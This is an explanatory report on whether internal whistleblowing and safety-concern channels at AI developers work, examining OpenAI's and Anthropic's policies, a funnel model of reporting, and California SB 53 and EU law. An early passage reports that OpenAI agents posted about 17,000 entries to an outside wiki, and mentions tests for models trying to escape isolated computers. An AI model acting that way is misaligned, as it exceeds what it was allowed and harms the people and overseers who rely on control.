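# Do internal channels for raising safety concerns at AI developers work?

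## Why AI developers have internal channels for safety concerns

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train and release large AI models. Like other large employers, they give staff several internal channels, or ways to report a problem within the company: a manager, the compliance team (which checks that the company obeys the law and its own rules), an anonymous hotline, a safety committee and the board of directors.

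Hotlines for reporting fraud and harassment have long been common. Some AI developers have promised, mostly since 2024 and partly under public pressure, that staff can use the same channels to warn that a model is dangerous or that a launch should be delayed. Staff asked for this because they know things that outsiders don't.

### What staff can see

Before a developer releases a model, its staff test it. For example, they may try to get instructions for making a weapon out of it, or give it a task on a few isolated computers and watch whether it tries to get out. They read the raw results, while the public later gets a summary if the company publishes one. They also work with models that nobody outside the company has yet, and some of them attend the meeting where managers decide on the launch.

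In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how good the protective measures are and how large the risks are, and have only weak duties to share any of it with governments. California has since written some disclosure duties into law. But, as the news site Transformer argued in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, probably only insiders can reveal whether a company follows its own voluntary safety standards, and some dangers could arise while a model is still in use only inside the company.

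An episode from 2026 illustrates the gap between what AI developers know and what outsiders know. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had written to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) complained that OpenAI kept at least one such incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch runs an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the lack of disclosure. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an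 OpenAI staffer who had told Time magazine that the trouble with the agents felt like "a big warning shot" from outside, and who contrasted this with related incidents inside the company.

Outsiders were eventually able to find the wiki posts because the agents had left traces on a public site. Most safety concerns are more like a bad test result, which leaves no such trace, than like a hijacked wiki. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a fraud in one test run out of fifty, and nobody has checked whether the fix works on the final version. Or suppose the team assigned to attack the model before launch to find its weak spots ("red-teaming") gets three days instead of two weeks. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists both kinds of problem, insufficient safeguards and gaps in red-teaming, among its examples of an AI safety concern.

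### Voice, silence, dissent, escalation, whistleblowing

A tester on the team that got three days for testing might think Thursday's launch is premature. Her company has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework sets no minimum number of test days, so nobody has broken a rule.

*Voice* is telling someone inside the organisation who could act about a problem or a disagreement. She uses voice if she tells the launch manager, who could postpone, but not if she only grumbles over lunch to a friend who can do nothing about Thursday. *Silence* is knowingly holding back a concern that one could have raised, so a colleague who never noticed the shortened test is not silent in this sense. The two look alike from the outside, so an empty hotline log could mean that employees noticed no problems or that they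 held back their concerns.

Her objection to the launch is also *dissent*, meaning stated disagreement with a decision that someone has made or is about to make, whether or not the decision breaks a rule. Reporting a bug in the test software would have been voice but not dissent, because she would not have been disagreeing with anyone's decision. Managers usually welcome that kind of report much more than dissent.

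*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority than the person who first received it. For example, a launch manager might take an employee's objection to the safety committee, or the employee might go there herself after the manager turns her down. Asking a colleague at the manager's own level for an opinion is not escalation.

*Whistleblowing* is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Reporting to a regulator or the press is *external* whistleblowing, and many people use the word only for this. An employee who uses the company hotline to report that a manager has falsified test results is engaging in *internal* whistleblowing.

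It is less clear whether the tester would be a whistleblower. She believes there is a danger, so a report to the safety committee would count under the broad definition. The usual legal idea is narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation (harm done to someone for raising a concern) for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. The tester's disagreement about a date is none of these.

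### Why a misconduct hotline fits badly

When someone reports a theft to an ordinary hotline, an investigator typically collects documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. If so, the company disciplines the thief and closes the case.

The tester's concern would stall on the same route, because the investigator would find no broken rule. Even a plain breach of the company's own promises might not help her in court. Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model without following the protocol in the company's safety policy may clearly pose a risk and still violate no existing law. OpenAI's first published policy (OpenAI, 2024) counted only violations of laws, regulation or company policies as AI safety concerns, though the 2026 version is broader. The 2024 policy referred objections to a launch to the teams responsible for the subject,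 which for the tester could well mean the people she had just argued with.

The law is slightly broader than the letter-writers of 2024 suggested. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites American statutes that protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. One covers federal employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Another covers railway workers who report a hazardous condition, and an Illinois statute uses wording close to the federal one. But the federal employee statute doesn't protect staff at private AI companies, and it is unclear how well its wording fits AI risks. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that "public health" might cover some catastrophic risks and less clearly others,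 such as the risk from highly persuasive AI.

Another difficulty is that competent people disagree about risk. Bommasani and colleagues write that severe harm from AI is possible and that experts differ on how probable it is. A company's files can show whether a manager falsified a result, but whether three days of red-teaming are enough is a judgement on which two good testers might differ. OpenAI acknowledges this in its 2026 policy, which describes safety concerns as open to "good faith disagreements" and explains that the company's review of them is not a formal investigation.

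A manager who overrules a tester's safety concern may be right, so the decision doesn't prove that the channel failed. But a company can also dismiss any inconvenient warning as a difference of opinion, and outsiders have difficulty telling the two cases apart. Judging a channel therefore requires a better measure than how often objectors win.

The evidence is also confidential, so the tester cannot send her results to a professor she trusts and ask whether she is overreacting. OpenAI (2026), in the announcement of its revised policy, distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still forbids the second, except for disclosures that the law protects, and gives national security as a reason. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that these could expose trade secrets, although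 Anthropic did support the law that California passed in 2025. The worry is fair, because a description of how a model works can help a competitor copy it, but confidentiality covers far more than that. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which someone could use to replicate a system, from confidential information in general, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The tester's three days belong in the second group.

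Secrecy also makes public warnings less credible. When Saunders and the other signatories went public, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the newsletter Platformer, objected that they called the company reckless without offering many details. The objection is reasonable, and so is the reply that the signatories were complaining about confidentiality agreements. Someone with a concern like the tester's may therefore be able to both raise it and show her evidence only inside the company.

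People also tend to raise concerns internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites 2021 figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, showing that three quarters of those who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. The figure covers only people who went outside and turned out to be right, so it doesn't measure how many concerns companies resolve internally. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, describes a similar pattern in which people complain informally, usually more than once, then use the official channel, and go to the press as a last resort.

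### How the channels came about

In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports around the clock. The next month, Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter, Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the agreements forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, a restriction known as a non-disparagement clause. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

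The clause was hard to refuse because employees risked losing equity. Much of the pay at an AI startup is a stake in the company, and OpenAI's exit documents contained a provision under which the company might cancel "vested" equity, which employees had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

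Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. If he had not known, either nobody inside had objected to the provision or no objection had reached him, and either possibility suggests that the internal channels were not working well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former staff on 23 May to say that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also apologised and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the agreement bound both sides.

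The open letter known as "A Right to Warn" followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, six of them anonymous, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to tolerate open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

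Their last and most contentious demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but said staff should remain free to go to the public until then. When staff may go public therefore depends heavily on what counts as "adequate", and the letter's only tests for that are anonymity and the list of recipients.

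In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to a Washington Post report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. In October it published its three-page policy on raising concerns, becoming the first leading AI developer to do so.

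None of the others followed for more than a year. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the Berlin-based nonprofit that Koch co-leads, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies with more than 35 signatories, including scholars, legal experts and former AI company employees. AIWI grades companies only on transparency. A company at level 0 says it has a policy, a company at level 1 publishes the policy, and a company at level 2 also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many of the people who reported have since left. When the campaign page first went up, OpenAI was at level 1, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI were at level 0. One company, which Koch would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

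In December 2025 Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under documents that Anthropic had not made public. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, since California's governor had signed a law with whistleblower protections for AI staff less than three months before. In autumn 2025 Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own, though Google's general code of conduct lists channels for concerns, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one.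 At that point xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

Disputes in 2026 have been more about dismissals than policy documents. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January and three safety researchers in the autumn, and all four contest the company's reasons. No AI developer had reached AIWI's level 2 by the end of 2025, so outsiders can read what OpenAI and Anthropic promise but have very little evidence of what happens after someone raises a concern. Staff may never use a policy, or may use it for years without changing a launch. This report asks whether the channels change anything and how anyone could tell.

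## What it means for a channel to work

Someone who learns that an AI developer has a policy on raising concerns may infer that the company deals with the dangers its staff notice. That inference needs five further premises, and a policy document can't establish any of them:

1. Somebody on the staff notices the danger and judges it worth raising.
2. Somebody raises it.
3. The concern reaches a person with authority to decide, while there is still time to decide differently.
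4. The decision-maker weighs it on its merits, meaning on the evidence about the danger and not on who raised it or how inconvenient it is.
5. The company carries out the decision.

For the tester whose team got three days for red-teaming, this chain could break at any step. She might decide that three days are probably enough. She might think they are too few but tell nobody, or tell a manager who doesn't pass the concern on until Friday. The safety committee might consider the revenue forecast before her results. Or it might grant her another week of testing, which her team then loses when the next deadline comes.

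For the channel to keep working, she must also learn the outcome and come to no harm. These conditions affect whether she and her colleagues speak up about the next launch, though not what happens to Thursday's. If Thursday's launch goes ahead and nobody tells her why, she can't know whether the committee studied her results and disagreed or never opened them.

A channel works to the extent that staff use it to report the dangers they notice, their concerns reach someone with authority in time to act, that person judges them on their merits, the company carries out the decision, and the people who spoke up learn the outcome and suffer no retaliation.

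Ratings of published documents measure what a company promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% on the criterion that the company "has a strong speak-up culture", because its safety framework refers to the policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. OpenAI's hotline does take anonymous reports, so the score is harsh even as a rating of the company's promises. A perfect score would not have shown whether anyone uses the hotline.

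### The chain in numbers

Take 100 dangers that staff at some company have noticed. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Share that passes | Dangers left | Dangers left if staff raise 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judge the danger worth raising | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| Somebody raises it | 0.5 (or 0.75) | 40 | 60 |
| It reaches someone who can decide, in time | 0.6 | 24 | 36 |
| That person weighs it on its merits | 0.7 | 16.8 | 25.2 |
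| The company carries out the decision | 0.8 | 13.4 | 20.2 |

The company deals with about 13 of the 100, although no single step loses more than half. Here, "deals with" means that somebody with authority weighed the danger and the company carried out that person's decision, which may have been to accept the risk.

If staff raised three quarters of the dangers they thought worth raising, instead of half, the total would rise to about 20. If they raised all of them, it would rise only to 27, because the later steps would still lose two thirds of them.

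Even that is optimistic, since it assumes that changing one share doesn't affect the others. A compliance team that suddenly gets 50% more concerns may read each one less carefully. If the share of concerns weighed on their merits fell from 0.7 to 0.5 as a result, the company would deal with about 14 dangers, hardly more than before the campaign.

Counts for the later steps are scarce. *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1995) called research on what makes whistleblowers effective in getting wrongdoing stopped "woefully absent". *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024) still described theory about what happens between employees speaking up and the results as "nascent".

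One of the few counts comes from health care. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that people raised with those who had more authority. The team immediately rejected most of them, but 49 that it had apparently rejected were later implemented. The ideas were for improving the team's work, and some were presumably not worth adopting, so the count can't be used as an estimate for safety warnings. The 49 ideas took between 41 and 74 weeks. That delay matters more for AI developers, because the tester's objection loses most of its value on Thursday, while a good idea for a clinic is usually still good a year later.

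### Several witnesses

The second share in the table counts dangers, but people decide whether to speak, and several people usually know about the same danger. Suppose three testers know about the shortened test, and each would raise it with probability 0.3. If their decisions are independent, so that knowing what one does doesn't help you predict what the others do, all three stay silent with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. At least one speaks about 66% of the time, and with ten witnesses this rises to 97%. On this reasoning, even a company full of timid people would hear about nearly every danger that many of them know about.

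The reasoning fails if the testers share a *futility belief*, the belief that raising a concern would change nothing. Imagine that in half of all teams everyone holds this belief and nobody speaks, while in the other half each member speaks with probability 0.6. The average tester still speaks with probability 0.3, so a survey of individuals would show no difference from the independent case. But with three witnesses, somebody now speaks only 47% of the time, because a report comes from 94% of the teams without the belief and from none of the teams with it. Ten witnesses raise the figure to almost 50%, which is the limit because teams with the belief stay silent whatever their size.

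Beliefs about speaking up seem to cluster within work groups. *Speaking Up in Groups* (Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, 2011) surveyed 253 engineers in 42 work groups at a chemical company in India and asked group leaders to rate how much each engineer spoke up. A group's shared beliefs about whether speaking up was safe and effective predicted how much its members spoke up, even after accounting for how satisfied each member was and how strongly they identified with the group. The study measured beliefs and behaviour without changing either, so some groups may believe in speaking up because they already do a lot of it.

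In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations. They found that people in the same team tended to share taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, and so did people in the same organisation. Organisation-wide beliefs are worse for a safety committee. If only the red team has given up on speaking up, someone in the security team may still report the danger, but a belief shared across the company silences both teams.

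Witnesses can also discourage each other from speaking up, even if they don't believe it would be futile. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The voice bystander effect* that the more employees know a piece of information, the less responsible each of them feels for telling a manager. They tested this in a survey of teams at a Fortune 500 company, a laboratory experiment with students and an experiment in which working adults responded to a scenario. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the effect held after the researchers allowed for whether participants thought speaking up was safe and would make a difference.

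If each of the three testers counts on the other two to speak, and so speaks with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance that anyone speaks is only 27%. That is lower than the 30% chance that a tester who knew she was the only witness would speak. A shortened test that the whole team jokes about may therefore be less likely to reach the committee than one that a single person noticed.

### Working and agreeing

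A channel can work and still reject a concern. The committee might spend an hour on the tester's results, ask a second team to look at them, conclude that earlier tests already covered the part she had to skip, and launch on Thursday. If somebody then explains this to her, the channel has met every condition in the definition.

Satterstrom and colleagues see some value in a thoughtful rejection. When the decision-maker gives reasons, the person who spoke up and everyone who heard can learn from them, and that person can decide whether to drop the idea, propose another or keep pushing. They also warn against taking rejection as a sign that the idea was bad. Some of the common reasons they list for rejection have nothing to do with merit, such as people higher up not wanting to give away work they regard as theirs or to take on more.

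A channel that always agreed with the employee would work poorly because it would give every tester a veto over every launch. The 100 dangers in the table are all real, but the staff who notice them will also worry about things that turn out to be harmless. If the company delayed a launch for each of those too, managers would probably start steering people away from the channel.

### Three hard cases

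Suppose the committee weighs the tester's concern fairly and dismisses it, and a month later people are using the model for exactly the fraud she had worried about. By the definition, the channel still worked, because the committee could go only by what it knew when it decided. One wrong dismissal is therefore weak evidence against a channel. But if the committee wrongly dismissed ten concerns, and each dismissal let a launch go ahead on time, that would be strong evidence that it was not weighing concerns on their merits, even if its minutes suggested that it was.

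The case also shows that the original inference supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because a fair hearing doesn't guarantee a right answer. If decision-makers wrongly dismissed a quarter of the real dangers they weighed fairly, the company would have reduced only about 10 of the 13 dangers it dealt with.

Now suppose the tester is right, but the launch manager postpones Thursday's launch because he is short of servers and her objection gives him a respectable excuse. The delay reduces the danger and satisfies the tester, but the channel still failed at the fourth step. The next tester will find this out when she objects at a time when there are enough servers. Someone who judged the channel by counting delayed launches would record this case as a success.

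The last case is a hotline that nobody has used for two years because line managers settle every concern. If they really do, the company's channels are working, since a manager is a channel too. The definition therefore has to apply to all the routes together. To judge the hotline alone, we need to know what would happen to a concern that a manager had refused to pass on. An empty log can't show that, though a test report might. The hotline may even be part of the reason managers handle concerns well, because they have a motive to listen when staff can go over their heads.

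A manager settles the tester's concern, in the sense meant here, if he has the power to add a week of testing and does so. But a manager without that power who talks her out of worrying has stopped the concern at the third step, and nobody above him will know about it.

### Judging by procedure or by outcome

The definition mostly follows a *procedural standard*, under which a channel works if the right people make decisions with adequate information. OpenAI uses a version of this standard in its policy for safety concerns. Under an *outcome standard*, a channel works if it reduces danger. Near and Miceli focused on an outcome when they asked what helps whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped.

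The main argument for judging a channel by its procedure is that outcomes depend heavily on luck when the harm is rare. Suppose each launch that goes ahead over a justified objection has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A company that ignored every such objection would have about an 82% chance of getting through twenty such launches without serious harm. Until a launch caused harm, its safety record would look the same as a careful company's, but an outsider with access to the files could tell the two companies apart after the first launch.

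American prosecutors already accept part of this argument when they judge ordinary compliance programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which helps prosecutors decide how much credit to give a company for its programme, states that misconduct does not by itself show that the programme was ineffective, since no programme can prevent every crime.

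The problem with the procedural standard is that the company usually decides who the right people are and how much information is adequate. It may choose executives who have already promised investors a launch date. A committee could also meet the standard while overruling every objection, as long as it read all the documents and heard the objections.

An outcome standard is more likely to catch that committee. It is also closer to what staff and the public care about, which is whether raising a concern reduces the danger. But applying it requires knowing which objections were right. This is often possible with a theft, because an auditor can check whether money is still going missing. It is harder when a committee delays a launch and the team fixes a weakness, because nobody can see what would have happened if the launch had gone ahead on schedule, and the team might have fixed the weakness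 without any objection. The outcome standard also rewards agreement, since a company could raise its score by accepting every objection, including groundless ones, and counting each as a danger reduced.

For a single concern, then, people can judge little besides the procedure. Outcomes become informative over several years and dozens of concerns. If the concerns a company overruled keep leading to incidents, while those it accepted mostly turn out to be trivial, its decision-makers are probably not weighing concerns on their merits, even if the paperwork looks good.

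The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a corporate compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources, and whether it works in practice, which includes its record of detecting other misconduct. Evaluating an AI developer's internal channel in the same way would require a dated record of each concern and the reasons for the decision about it, written before anyone knew how the launch would turn out.

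## What the published channels promise and what the law requires

Of the nine AI developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy. Both policies are detailed enough to show how the company would handle the tester's concern about three days of red-teaming. OpenAI would review it but sets no deadline for doing so. Under Anthropic's policy, it might not qualify for a formal report. California and the European Union also impose legal duties, but these cover only some staff and some dangers.

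### A safety concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy of January 2026 has separate tracks for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. The company encourages staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions, such as research meetings or launch reviews, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs. The tester therefore doesn't need her manager's permission. She can also stay anonymous while Compliance sends her questions through the hotline.

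Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. AIWI found it unclear whether these experts are inside or outside the company. This matters to the tester because the people who know most about red-teaming at OpenAI are probably her colleagues, perhaps including whoever set the three-day limit.

The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If Compliance and the experts conclude that they are, the matter can end there. Otherwise they can pass it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders on dangerous capabilities) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the launch manager has authority over the test schedule and has read the tester's objection, Compliance could close the case even though only the manager had judged whether three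 days were enough.

Even if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group hears a concern, that might not settle it, because the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

Compliance tells the tester when the review has ended, but it communicates outcomes only "to the extent appropriate", so she may never learn the conclusion. AIWI also found no way to appeal and no direct path to the board's committee for someone who disagrees with the result.

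The misconduct track is more definite. If the tester reported a colleague for fraud, Compliance would aim to acknowledge her report within two business days and would check for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. She would get an update within 30 days of reporting, except in unusual circumstances. If the case concerned retaliation, harassment or discrimination, the company might also contact her 30 to 45 days after closing it to ask whether anyone had retaliated against her.

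OpenAI sets none of these deadlines for safety concerns. A company can acknowledge a dispute about test days within two days as easily as a report of theft, even if the dispute may not call for a formal investigation. The tester also needs a quick answer more than someone reporting last year's expenses does.

The boundary between the tracks is also hard to apply. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it counts an *intentional* violation of its policies on safe development or testing as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, the report could belong on either track, depending on whether the team did so intentionally, which the person reporting usually can't tell. She would get firmer deadlines by alleging intent, but that is a more serious accusation against her colleagues and harder to support.

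OpenAI prohibits retaliation on both tracks. Its definition covers dismissal, demotion and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary, because otherwise nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. The exclusion also means that a dispute will often depend on whether a bad review was honest.

### A breach of the safety framework at Anthropic

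Anthropic (2026) released the current version of its policy to staff in February and published it on 24 March. The policy still covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, but it adds an informal route for employees to ask whether something might be a breach without triggering an investigation. Employees can file formal reports by email or through a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

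Formal reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for compliance with the framework. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post in December 2025. The policy names alternative recipients for reports that involve the officer. In the December version, according to AIWI, the alternative was the company's president. The board receives quarterly updates, and Anthropic tests the hotline periodically. These tests can show that messages arrive and are answered, but not that a real warning would change a decision.

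The informal route looks useful to the tester, who isn't sure that anything is wrong. But it covers only whether the company has breached its framework, and in her case the company hasn't.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its compliance with the first version of the framework illustrates the limited scope. The review listed several shortfalls, one of which was that the company had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk, and it later extended the interval to six months. An employee who noticed the delay could have reported a clear case of noncompliance, but one who thought the evaluations themselves were too short might have had no noncompliance to report, even though that problem could matter far more.

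What the channel covers also changes whenever the framework does. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for replacing its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Someone who believes Anthropic ought to pause might have been able to report a breach under the old text, but may only have a disagreement with the company under the new one.

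Anthropic's other whistleblowing policy, which remains internal, may be broader. In the survey for the previous edition of the index, the company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing rules explicitly cover credible safety concerns even if no specific policy has been broken. So the tester would apparently have a way to report the concern at Anthropic too, but outsiders can't read how the company would handle the report.

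### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its answers to an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind said that staff can report safety concerns anonymously even when nobody has broken a rule. It also chose the most generous option on deadlines: an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to go to regulators if the company misses them. In 2026 it told the Institute that nothing had changed since those answers. Yet the Institute's 2026 index gave Google 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback. Nobody outside the company can check whether the answers or the scores are right while the policy remains internal.

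Only covered individuals can read Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the company's public code of conduct lists the reporting channels. In 2026 Meta said it was developing another protocol for reports that it had not complied with its safety framework or that its AI posed a substantial danger to the public. These reports would go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. At least the Chief AI Officer also has a large stake in launches.

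xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. In its earlier answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said that its policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, and it selected none of the options for safety concerns. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines. The tester's concern would have had no clear place there. These answers date from 2025, and California's law may have forced changes since.

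### What the law requires

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly, and found no binding language in OpenAI's. If a company broke its promise to the tester, she would probably need to rely on a statute.

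The best-known federal protection for corporate whistleblowers may not help someone who uses an internal channel. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. They do not cover an employee who tells only the compliance team that her company is deceiving investors.

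According to AIWI, people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. This figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, because an employer can retaliate only against people it knows have complained, and reports to a regulator often stay confidential. Still, the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, particularly if the company's lawyers handle the reports. If staff at AI developers took this advice, even a well-run channel would miss many of the most serious concerns.

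Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill to close part of this gap in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish people for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it would protect workers who warned only their own boss. According to Legisletter's guide to the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and had not moved by June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

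California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to run an internal reporting channel. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must let covered employees report anonymously and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.

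The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the remaining duties. Every quarter, the company must give a summary of the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those whom a report implicates. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

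These duties are stronger than anything in OpenAI's safety track, but they apply to fewer concerns. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester probably qualifies, but an engineer in another department who finds the same problem may not. The report must also concern either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that sometimes gives usable instructions for an ordinary fraud would normally fall far below that threshold.

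The other ground may help the tester more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that launches without a test required by its framework may now be breaking California law, which largely closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues pointed out. Unlike Dodd-Frank, SB 53 also protects covered employees who report such a breach only to their manager or to a covered colleague with authority to correct it, but the tester has no such breach to report.

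OpenAI's policy doesn't fully reflect these duties. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, or a separate process when senior leaders are involved. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee who relied on the policy wouldn't know what to expect. AIWI did praise the company for letting all staff use the anonymous line for these concerns.

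The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run internal channels, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive's protections to people who report breaches of the act. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee in Dublin or Paris could argue that a severely shortened test was a breach. OpenAI's appendix protects good-faith reports by staff in the EU even when it is unclear whether the law has been broken.

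The Directive also protects some public disclosures, which comes close to the most contentious demand of the 2024 open letter. According to OpenAI's appendix, an employee may have protection for going to the press if earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time. The same applies if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that telling the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act encourages companies to tell workers about their whistleblower protections every year, and treats anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

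The deadlines differ as follows:

| Source of the duty | Acknowledgement | Updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concern | No deadline | None promised | Notice that the review has ended, no deadline |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Aim of 2 business days | Within 30 days of the report | Notice once resolved |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk or breach of the act | No deadline | Monthly | No deadline |
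| EU Directive, breach of EU law | 7 days | None required | Feedback within 3 months |

None of these would guarantee the tester an answer before Thursday.

### How outsiders score the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can appeal. It groups the items into five categories and averages the category scores:

| Company | Policy quality, 0–10 | Main evidence |
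|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
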